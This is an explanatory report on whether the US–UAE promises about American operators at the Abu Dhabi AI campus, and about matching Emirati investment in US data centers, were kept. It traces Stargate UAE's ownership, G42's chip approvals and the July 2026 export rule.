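# The Abu Dhabi AI campus: were the US–UAE promises on American operators and matching US investment kept?

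## What the two governments promised in May 2025

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned group of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled it on 15 May 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. The plan is for a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, which is the electrical power its data centers can draw. The industry measures the size of data centers this way because power limits how many chips they can run. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* estimates that the finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. The largest AI cluster in the world at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips.

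G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is leading construction of the campus. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster on which G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The cluster's first 200 megawatts (MW) are due in 2026. The campus as a whole is meant for hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that run very large data centers.

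The UAE's sovereign wealth funds manage over $3.1 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026). But the country lacked advanced chips. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the Gulf states see AI as central to their economies after oil, and only the United States could sell them these chips in bulk. Washington wanted Gulf capital for American AI, and wanted the UAE to build on American technology rather than Chinese.

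An export license is a government permit to send a controlled product abroad. For advanced AI chips, companies get it from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. US rules require a license for these chips worldwide, but under guidance of 13 May 2025, BIS enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters in some of them. The UAE was then in one of those groups, Country Group D:4, which exists because of concern about missile technology, as BIS recounts in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). For AI chips in particular, the concern was China. A Reuters report, KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, traces the earlier limits on the UAE to Washington's fear that China could get the technology, and Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf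 stir China fears back home* (2025) shows that this fear continued after the deal. Who would run the campus was therefore a security matter from the start, and the license requirement gave Washington a say in it.

### Who would operate the campus

The main source for the operator promise is the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release of 15 May, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It contains three different descriptions of how the campus will run. According to the body of the release, G42 will build the campus, which will then be "operated in partnership with several US companies". A paragraph later, the computing is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then states that in the UAE "American companies will operate the data centers" and will also provide cloud services, under American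 management, to the wider region.

Operating a data center can mean owning the building, keeping the power and cooling going, owning the servers and the chips inside them, or running the cloud software through which customers use those chips. One company can do all of this, but often a landlord runs the building and a cloud company rents it and fills it with its own machines, in which case either could fairly call itself the operator.

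The partnership wording is the weakest of the three. US partners could have almost any share of the work, and G42 could be the senior partner. The reservation is about something else, namely who gets the computing, and its soft spot is the word "approved". The Commerce Department did not say who does the approving, or whether an approved provider has to be American. A G42 subsidiary might qualify. Nor did the department define "hyperscalers", which leaves some doubt about OpenAI, a developer of AI models that uses computing on that scale but has mostly rented it from others. (There is a looser line still near the top of the release, where the campus is "home to US hyperscalers and large enterprises". Whether the enterprises must be American is anyone's guess.)

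Lutnick's sentence, read in the ordinary way, rules out an Emirati operator, but only he said it. In his statement, directly above Lutnick's in the release, Sheikh Tahnoon spoke of collaboration and innovation but did not mention operators.

Lutnick went further three weeks later, on 4 June 2025, when Senator Chris Coons asked him about the UAE deal at a Senate appropriations subcommittee hearing. According to Rev's transcript, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, he said the administration would let allies buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator" and provided that "the cloud that touches that data center is an approved American operator". He added, "So we control it while it's over there." Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025) reports the same condition almost word for word.

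Lutnick's testimony is stricter than anything in the May release, since it puts both the data center and the cloud under American control and requires both companies to seek approval. But he was stating a policy for allies in general, so the testimony does not show that the UAE had agreed to these terms. Alford (2025), a congressman who wrote to Lutnick that July, took the testimony as "key elements of an AI diffusion framework", a set of export terms for the whole world.

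Some hypothetical arrangements show how far apart the statements are.

| Arrangement | "Operated in partnership with several US companies" | "Reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" | "American companies will operate the data centers" | Lutnick's condition of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Emirati landlord owns and runs the buildings; US hyperscalers rent them and run their own chips | Met | Met | Met only if running the chips counts as operating the data center | Met for the cloud, doubtful for the data center |
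| A G42 subsidiary wins approval as a cloud provider and runs its own chips beside those of US companies | Met | Met | Broken | Broken |
| US contractors run the buildings and the chips for G42, which keeps the computing for its own AI models | Met | Broken | Met | Met, if the contractors have approval and also run the cloud |

The main arrangement to watch is one in which G42 owns the entire cluster and US companies can only rent their portions. Soon after the announcement, Just Security wrote that Washington might come to fear that one national project would gather all the chips on the site, especially under that arrangement. Such a deal would be consistent with most of the Commerce release. Whether it would be consistent with Lutnick's words depends on what he meant by "operate", which he did not explain.

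The Emirati account differs again. Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, wrote on 28 May of "approved UAE organizations acquiring regulated U.S. technologies" inside what he called a Regulated Technology Environment, with regular audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments. For US companies he claimed "direct involvement", which is much less than operation. On this account, Emirati organizations would hold some American chips themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies would run everything. It does fit the press reports, repeated by Lawfare, of a share for G42.

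### What the UAE would put into American data centers

The matching promise comes from a White House fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals*. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had signed an AI agreement in which the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE".

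The UAE's matching investment is measured in physical data centers. The White House linked the agreement to an older Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, but it set no dollar amount for the data centers. Money that the UAE spends on shares in American AI companies or on chip factories therefore does not count toward the match. The match also has no deadline. If the campus takes many years to reach 5 GW, the American data centers could lag far behind it, and there would be no specific date on which the UAE had broken its promise.

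The UAE can keep its matching promise by investing in, building or financing US data centers. It therefore need not build anything, and "finance" could cover a loan to a project that an American company had already decided on. The fact sheet also doesn't say how to count a partial stake. If an Emirati fund bought a tenth of a 1 GW site in Texas, the loosest reading would credit the UAE with the full 1 GW, enough to match all of Stargate UAE. Credit in proportion to the stake would be 100 MW, half of Stargate UAE's first phase.

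It is also unclear what has to be matched. "Those in the UAE" might mean the whole planned campus, the part of it running on a given date, or every data center in the country, including those that predate the deal. "Powerful" could refer to electricity or to computing, and a site with newer chips can do more computing with the same electricity.

In June, Lutnick used a different unit, the number of chips. Coons had told him that he feared dependence on computing in the Middle East. Lutnick replied that if the UAE bought a significant number of chips, it would also have to invest in the United States and build data centers there "for an equal amount of chips". "That's required," he said. This is tougher than the fact sheet in two ways: the obligation starts when the UAE buys chips, and Lutnick asked for investing and building where the White House had allowed financing. In a letter to Lutnick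 about export limits later that month, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that agreements should count total computing power instead of chips, because chips will become far more capable. The same argument applies to matching investment, since equal numbers of old and new chips don't provide equal computing power.

In the same statement of 28 May, Al Otaiba spoke of "dual investments". He described a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, with 200 MW planned in 2026. For the American side he gave no size or date, only "UAE investment into digital infrastructure in the U.S.", which could include fiber-optic cable. The embassy's website has two versions of the statement, both dated 28 May, and the other version lists the 1 GW Stargate UAE instead of the 5 GW campus. If the American half is supposed to equal the Emirati half, the 5 GW version would require five times as much investment in the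 US from the UAE as the 1 GW version.

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced easier export terms for the UAE. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), reported that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise "to make matching investments in U.S. AI digital infrastructure buildout". This is good evidence that the US government still regarded the match as part of the deal. But the promise now referred to investments rather than data centers of a certain size, and BIS did not say how the investments would be measured.

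### An agreement without a public text

All of these describe an agreement that the two governments call the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. As of December 2026, neither government appears to have published the agreement itself. The closest available text is a four-paragraph summary, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) contains the same paragraphs.

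The summary contains neither the promise on American operators nor the one on matching US investment. The United States will "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the first 1 GW data center, subject to "robust US security standards". The two governments will also work together to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, which reads more like a benefit to the UAE than an obligation on it. A working group was to be formed within 30 days. The full text may well contain both promises, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

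Congress has also had trouble getting the text. At the June hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Lutnick to send it, with any side letters and security annexes, before BIS issued licenses. Lutnick offered to go over it with him privately and left the question of release to the State Department. He also told Van Hollen the deal was "not a legally-binding commitment" but a framework. When the House Select Committee on China wrote to Lutnick three weeks later, it cited a press release on the campus and referred to a "reported" limit on chips, which suggests it was not working from the text.

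The deal may have to be made public even though it is not binding. In 2022 Congress changed the law so that the secretary of state must give Congress the text of "qualifying non-binding instruments" as well as binding agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. GAO, the audit office of Congress, says that the change took effect in September 2023 and that the State Department must generally publish such instruments too, within 120 days. It is unclear whether the department counts the May 2025 framework as one of these instruments.

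Without the text of the deal, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether American operation is one of its terms or Lutnick's interpretation of it. Nor can they tell what the rule is for approving cloud providers, what unit and timetable apply to the matching investment, or what the penalty is, if any, for falling short. The United States could withdraw or limit export licenses if it believed the UAE had broken the terms, as Just Security pointed out. Officials from the two governments met in a working group on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), and the US side restated its commitment to Emirati access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

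The promises can therefore only be checked against what officials said in public. Checking the operator promise requires evidence of who owns the Abu Dhabi data centers, who keeps them running, whose chips are inside, and who sells time on them. It also requires evidence of whether any Emirati company has approval to receive chips or provide cloud services there, and on what terms.

To check the matching promise, we first have to compare capacity in megawatts. We need to know how much is running in the UAE and how much is only planned, which American data centers have received Emirati money, and how much of each one's capacity the UAE can fairly claim. It would also help to know whether those data centers would have been built without the UAE, although the White House's wording doesn't require that they depend on it.

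## Who builds, owns and runs the Abu Dhabi campus

Control of a data center has four parts: the land, building and power supply; the chips; the servers and cloud software; and the use of the computing power by tenants or customers. At Stargate UAE, an Emirati company holds the building and probably the chips. The partners have named two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, to run the machines, and OpenAI will probably also be the main user.

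### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

The six partners set out their roles in a joint release on 22 May 2025, a week after the presidents unveiled the campus (SoftBank Group, *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). G42 builds the cluster and, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, said it would also pay for the buildings. Its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers, the largest data center provider in the UAE, is developing the site. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, and the American investment firm Silver Lake became minority shareholders in Khazna in April 2025, though Silver Lake's stake doesn't amount to American control of the buildings.

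The partners plan to power the campus with nuclear, solar and natural gas, but they did not name a power supplier or the landowner. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Emirati suppliers would presumably have to provide most of that power.

Nvidia supplies the chips as part of its GB300 systems. According to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), the market research firm TrendForce estimated that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so the first 200 MW could run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. The partners did not announce who would own the chips.

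G42 is the most likely owner of the chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, lists the owner as "G42 (likely)" in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. It bases this partly on reported export agreements under which "G42 and/or Oracle" could buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, enough to fill the first phase within a year. Under that wording, the buyer could also be Oracle, which owns the chips at an American Stargate site that OpenAI also uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

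A US official has also described G42 as an owner. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, on "the clusters in the UAE used and owned by G42". Helberg was praising a monitoring system that G42 had agreed to build, which would let US officials check who uses those clusters. He did not name Stargate UAE, and G42 could own clusters elsewhere in the country. The embassy also reports that the UAE had received its first batch of advanced Nvidia chips by May 2026, but it doesn't name the recipient or the site, so it isn't publicly established who owns them.

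Ownership matters because it outlasts an operating contract. If G42 owns the chips, it can look for another operator or run them itself when the contract with the Americans ends, as far as US export rules allow. Lutnick's assurance to the Senate that "we control it while it's over there" would then depend on those rules and the contract.

The evidence for American operation is strongest for the servers and cloud software. According to the joint release, the cluster will be "built by G42 and operated by OpenAI and Oracle". G42 co-issued that release, so it is better evidence than a US official's description of the deal. G42 still described the arrangement this way in late October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

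OpenAI's role as an operator is less clear. Its announcement, *Introducing Stargate UAE*, presents the cluster as a partnership and doesn't call OpenAI the operator. The partners also didn't explain how OpenAI and Oracle would divide the work. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, spoke of pairing "Oracle's AI-optimized cloud" with national infrastructure, so a natural guess is that Oracle will run the cloud and OpenAI will mostly use it. Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank's role is vague. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said only that the company was "proud to support" the project.

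Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the cluster's user, and OpenAI will have many Emirati customers. Ellison said the platform would let every UAE government agency and commercial institution connect its data to advanced AI models, and OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI has since signed more agreements in Abu Dhabi, some for the public sector (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). None of this breaks the reservation for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, as long as the Emirati customers buy from such a company. A sale through Oracle would qualify even if OpenAI doesn't count as a hyperscaler.

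These roles are close to the arrangement Just Security had worried about, with G42 as owner and US companies as tenants. Lutnick's May 2025 promise of American operators would be kept if operating means running the servers, but not if it also includes owning the building or the chips.

### The other 4 gigawatts

The operator promise for the 4 GW of the campus outside Stargate UAE depends on tenants that G42 was still looking for in September 2025. G42 was negotiating with Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI but had no agreements, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks cited in Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). Talks with Google and Microsoft, which owns shares in G42, were the furthest along. Six weeks later, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described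 the talks with those two as "advanced".

The same person said G42 was also developing a plan for "digital embassies", under which foreign governments would keep their data in the UAE. This case is harder to judge than that of OpenAI's Emirati customers because it depends on who rents out the space. If a foreign government rents space on the campus from Google, the computing still goes through a US hyperscaler. Renting directly from G42 would break the reservation unless G42 itself is an approved cloud provider.

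Microsoft, one of the five companies, announced a capacity deal with G42 in November 2025. Khazna would deliver the 200 MW expansion, with the first of it coming online before the end of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*. The companies did not name a site, so the deal does not show that Microsoft is leasing capacity on the campus, even though Khazna is also building the campus and the first phase of Stargate UAE is also 200 MW. Microsoft (2025), describing its investments in the UAE, wrote of "our datacenters across the country" and did not mention the campus.

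There is some reason to think that most of Microsoft's 200 MW is elsewhere. According to S&P Global (2025), Khazna already operated 25 facilities with a total capacity of more than 360 MW and was building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, for the second half of 2026. At the Stargate site, satellite images from 16 November 2025 showed two partly built buildings and no clear evidence that work had begun on others. Epoch AI counts both buildings toward Stargate UAE's first 200 MW and estimates that such a building takes about a year and a half to complete. Another pair begun after those images would not be ready until around mid-2027, too late for Microsoft's date. The Ajman building fits the date better, although the companies did not name it in their announcement. Microsoft could also have taken space in the two Stargate buildings, or in a part of the campus that Epoch AI did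 not examine.

The Microsoft deal does show a different way of dividing the layers.

| Layer | Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Microsoft's 200 MW expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Building | G42, through Khazna | Khazna |
| Chips | Not announced; probably G42 | Not announced; probably Microsoft, which ships chips to the UAE under its own US licenses |
| Servers and cloud software | OpenAI and Oracle | Microsoft, for its Azure cloud |
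| Users | OpenAI and, through it and Oracle, Emirati institutions | Azure customers, including Emirati public bodies |

Microsoft's model fits more definitions of "operate" than Stargate UAE's does, because an American company probably owns the chips as well as running them. But if Microsoft's expansion is not on the campus, it does not help fill the remaining 4 GW with American operators.

It is unclear whether Google, Amazon, Meta or xAI has signed for space on the campus since the talks of 2025. The UAE Embassy lists xAI among the UAE's "strategic alliances", which does not necessarily mean it has a lease. When Reuters asked the project's American partners for comment in September 2026, it approached OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, but none of the five companies from the 2025 talks. This weakly suggests that the group of American partners had not visibly grown, though a company can sign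 a lease without announcing it.

### What is running now

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced that any part of Stargate UAE is live. Since the launch, the companies have promised the first 200 MW for 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, said the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 workers were on the site at the time.

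That date passed without an opening. By June 2026 the target was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). On 26 October, EconoTimes reported that G42 still expected the 200 MW in 2026 but had given no specific date.

Epoch AI's entry, updated on 23 November, lists the site as under construction with no capacity running. It projects that the first two buildings will be operational on 1 December 2026, based on images from November 2025. At that time the buildings looked three to six months behind Khazna's Ajman data center, which was more than a year late, but were going up faster. The images are too old to show whether the machines are on now. The UAE Embassy promises 500 MW on the campus in 2026, two and a half times what G42 has announced, and does not explain the figure.

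Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to complete the whole 1 GW cluster within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). But a G42 spokesperson confirmed a date only for the first 200 MW, and the remaining 800 MW and the wider campus had no confirmed timeline, according to Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, but it also relies on the 2025 images, which predate the war with Iran.

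OpenAI and Oracle have been announced as operators of Stargate UAE, but there is nothing there to operate yet, so the promise about American operators can't yet be kept or broken at that site.

### The war with Iran and the new site plan

The war began in February 2026. After US and Israeli airstrikes on its territory, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target and showing its supposed location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which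 hosts US troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

State-backed Emirati companies kept building the campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

But six people told Reuters anonymously that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project because of the war, and four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The six included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Two people said the first phase would go ahead at the original site, with some added protection from air attack, and that the rest would probably be spread over several locations. Officials were considering air defenses and underground buildings, as well as sites inside mountains for the most sensitive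 data, such as the military's. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan or how it would affect costs and timing.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This reply does not rule out the government redrawing the other phases while the first stays on schedule. However, the evidence for a dispersed network comes from unnamed sources, and the UAE has not announced one.

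If the UAE does spread the project across several sites, the promise about American operators may not apply to all of them. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced a single "5GW AI campus", and its lines on partnership with US companies and on reserved computing describe that campus. Read narrowly, they would not cover a data center in the mountains of Fujairah, on the other side of the country. It seems more sensible to read the promise as covering the whole 5 GW project wherever its buildings are, since Washington's concern was who would have access to the chips, and that concern is the same at any site. But the deal's text is unpublished, so this reading relies on the deal's purpose.

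Lutnick's words fit a network of data centers better than a single site. In May he spoke of American companies operating "the data centers" in the UAE, and his condition of June 2025 applied to chips that allies buy, without mentioning a site. Taken literally, however, his May sentence could also cover the 25 facilities that Khazna already had, which he is very unlikely to have meant.

A network of sites would also make the promise harder to check. An outsider can count the buildings on one fenced campus and ask who is in each, but separate sites could each have a different mix of landlord, chip owner and tenant, and some would be secret. The UAE would have the strongest reasons not to want a foreign operator at a site like a data center inside a mountain for Emirati military data. Khazna also builds and runs data centers all over the country, so somebody would have to decide which of its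 new buildings belong to the 5 GW project and are covered by the promise.

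## How US chip rules decide who may run the computing

An AI data center needs advanced chips, and sending them to Abu Dhabi requires the US government's permission. This gives the government a way to enforce the operator promise. An export license can name the company that receives the chips, limit who uses them and require audits and reports. US rules also cover transfers inside a country, so an American tenant on the campus could not hand its chips to a neighboring Emirati company without US permission. If the government wanted only American companies to run the computing, it could refuse permission to everyone else. It has less leverage once the chips have arrived, because its main remaining threat is to withhold future shipments.

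### The reported quota

*U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported on 13 May 2025, two days before the presidents unveiled the campus, that the Trump administration was considering a quota for the UAE of 500,000 top chips a year until 2027. According to its unnamed sources, G42 would get one-fifth, or 100,000 chips a year, and US companies building data centers in the country would get the other 400,000. Over the three years from 2025 to 2027, that would total 300,000 chips for G42 and 1.2 million for the US companies.

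The two governments were still negotiating when that report came out, and the quota has never become official. The White House and Commerce Department statements on the deal did not mention greater access to chips, as the Reuters report on KSL pointed out.

*American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, describes the preliminary agreement as lasting five years. The total would then be 2.5 million chips, with 500,000 going to G42. At TrendForce's figure of 140 kilowatts for a 72-chip server, G42's chips would draw a little under 1 GW, about the size of Stargate UAE, and the US companies' two million would take up most of the campus's other 4 GW. The match may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with G42 owning the chips in Stargate UAE and the hyperscalers bringing their own to the rest of the campus.

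If the US government had written this split into its licenses, four in five chips could only have gone to American companies, which would have secured most of the operator promise. Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers, and G42's fifth was always hard to reconcile with that unless G42 let an American company run its chips.

### The first approval went to G42

G42 got no approval for six months after the announcement. US officials feared that China could gain access to the technology, so they were weighing whether to sell chips directly to G42, according to Middle East Eye's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a G42 spokesperson replied that the company's security frameworks were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions". According to Semafor, G42's protocols already met industry standards,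 so the company had few improvements left to offer.

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the export of up to 35,000 GB300-class chips to G42, about a third of the yearly share in the press reports. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that this is enough for a 100 MW data center. TrendForce's figure, which covers only the servers, implies about 70 MW. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate UAE online, but 35,000 chips would not be enough for that on either estimate.

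The approval went to G42, an Emirati company, which looks bad for the promise of American operators, but G42 could still leave OpenAI and Oracle to run the chips. In a statement reposted in AI Spectrum India's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 linked the approval to Stargate UAE, a cluster "being built by G42 for OpenAI". The license might show whether the Commerce Department required American operators, but it is not public. The department mentioned only "rigorous security and reporting requirements". According to Just Security, the licenses also limited remote access from China.

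Al Otaiba promised in May 2025 that G42's security system for American chips, the Regulated Technology Environment, would come with audits and oversight by both governments. By spring 2026 the US State Department was calling the system "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government. The monitoring system for US officials that Helberg had praised is less certain. He told a hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build it, but after a meeting in March the State Department said only that G42 and its US partners were "exploring" it.

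The Senate Banking Democrats object to G42's role in a related project, an "Assurance Compute Framework" for protecting American chips. G42 announced it on 23 February as part of the State Department's Pax Silica program on AI supply chains. The senators' staff argue that G42 could use the framework to set standards that suit its own chip purchases. That is a fair worry about any company that helps write the rules it must follow, though it would matter less if US officials could see the data directly.

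These measures all presuppose that G42 will hold American chips. They would help Washington monitor the operator, but they don't require the operator to be American.

The March meeting looks late. In their May 2025 summary, the two governments agreed to form a working group within 30 days, by 14 June. Its first publicly recorded meeting appears to have been on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the deal and four months after G42's first chip approval. However, the deadline was only for forming the group, so the governments could have done that on time without holding a meeting.

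### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely replaced this licensing with a list of names. It moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which restrict exports because of concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology, and into A:5, the group with the most favorable treatment. BIS justified the move by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

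The move to A:5 would normally have ended the chip license requirement for everyone in the UAE. BIS kept the requirement and exempted only recipients on a new approved list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export rules. According to the Federal Register, the exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license? | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception? | Limits |
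|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" license applications involving it | No | The intention is not part of the regulation itself |
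| Other companies | No, but they may apply to join the list | No, but they may apply | The commerce secretary decides within 30 days |

The rule does not require an American operator. G42 can import chips without a license, install them in a Khazna building, run them with its own staff and sell the computing to Emirati customers. The Ministry of Defense can do the same for itself, which could matter if the UAE builds data centers inside mountains for military data. The rule also sets no annual quota and does not reserve four-fifths of the chips for US companies.

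The US chip rules favor American companies in some ways. Their approval has no end date and covers their subsidiaries, but among Emirati commercial companies BIS named only G42, its unit G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42. Khazna is not on the list, so it can apparently house the chips but cannot be their final recipient.

BIS could have gone further, as it did elsewhere. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. A similar rule for the UAE would have come much closer to the American control that Lutnick described to the Senate in June 2025.

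BIS nevertheless called the license-free access "consistent with the May 2025 U.S.-UAE Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework". If it is, the framework lets an Emirati company receive American chips without an American operator, and Lutnick described the deal as stricter than it was. Otherwise, the framework did require American operators, and BIS has dropped the requirement while claiming to follow the deal. It is impossible to tell which is true without the framework's text, which has not been published.

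It seems more likely that the deal always left room for G42. The Commerce Department's May 2025 wording allowed for "approved cloud service providers" and did not require them to be American. Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, now has approval to receive chips. The department may have meant a different kind of approval, but this is the only kind with a public procedure. The UAE Embassy describes a campus "built and operated with leading US technology companies and G42", which makes G42 one of the operators.

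### The April 2027 deadline

BIS's introduction to the rule approving G42 and Core42 sets an unusual condition. If the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approved status. The regulation itself does not contain this condition and only sets the approval to expire on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". BIS could therefore extend the approval even if G42 changed nothing, and G42 could still apply for ordinary licenses if the approval lapsed.

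BIS did not define "become U.S. companies", as Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). On the loosest reading, G42 could meet the requirement by transferring its data centers to a new Delaware company. In its chip rules, BIS usually applies a stricter test based on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Delaware company with a parent in Abu Dhabi would fail that test. A company sold to American investors might also fail if the headquarters stayed in Abu Dhabi.

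According to Just Security, Emirati officials had gone further and promised that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". A few days after BIS issued the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

On 4 September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* summarizes the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment. It already had American shareholders, including Microsoft and Silver Lake, but a majority sale would change who controls the company.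 As of early December 2026, with four months left, G42 does not appear to have announced a sale.

Even companies with US headquarters must be on the list to receive chips in the UAE without a license, and BIS can change the list. American ownership would probably make G42's place on the list safer, but TNW goes too far when it argues that such ownership is the only structure G42 would not have to renew, because it "converts a licence into a property right".

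A majority sale would also make Lutnick's statement that "American companies will operate the data centers" true of G42's own data centers, even if the same people kept running them from Abu Dhabi. Whether that would give Washington what it wanted depends on the terms, such as whether an American owner would appoint the board and control access to the machines, or a group of passive investors would leave the present chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, in charge.

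### Security and Chinese access

Critics of the July rule have mostly attacked the loss of security conditions. In Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the conditions the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments. They also think the United States will find it harder to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model, from theft. They write that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return.

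Their most serious charge concerned China. US export rules did not generally stop a foreign data center from renting computing to Chinese customers. BIS had held since 2009 that the rules did not cover computing provided over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centers came from conditions in the export licenses, and G42 no longer needed licenses.

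Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who led the Biden White House's policy on chip exports, also objected. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), he wrote that chips were already scarce and that sending more of them to the UAE would slow American AI development. BIS said the UAE's access to chips would not compromise the building of American data centers, but it gave no figures.

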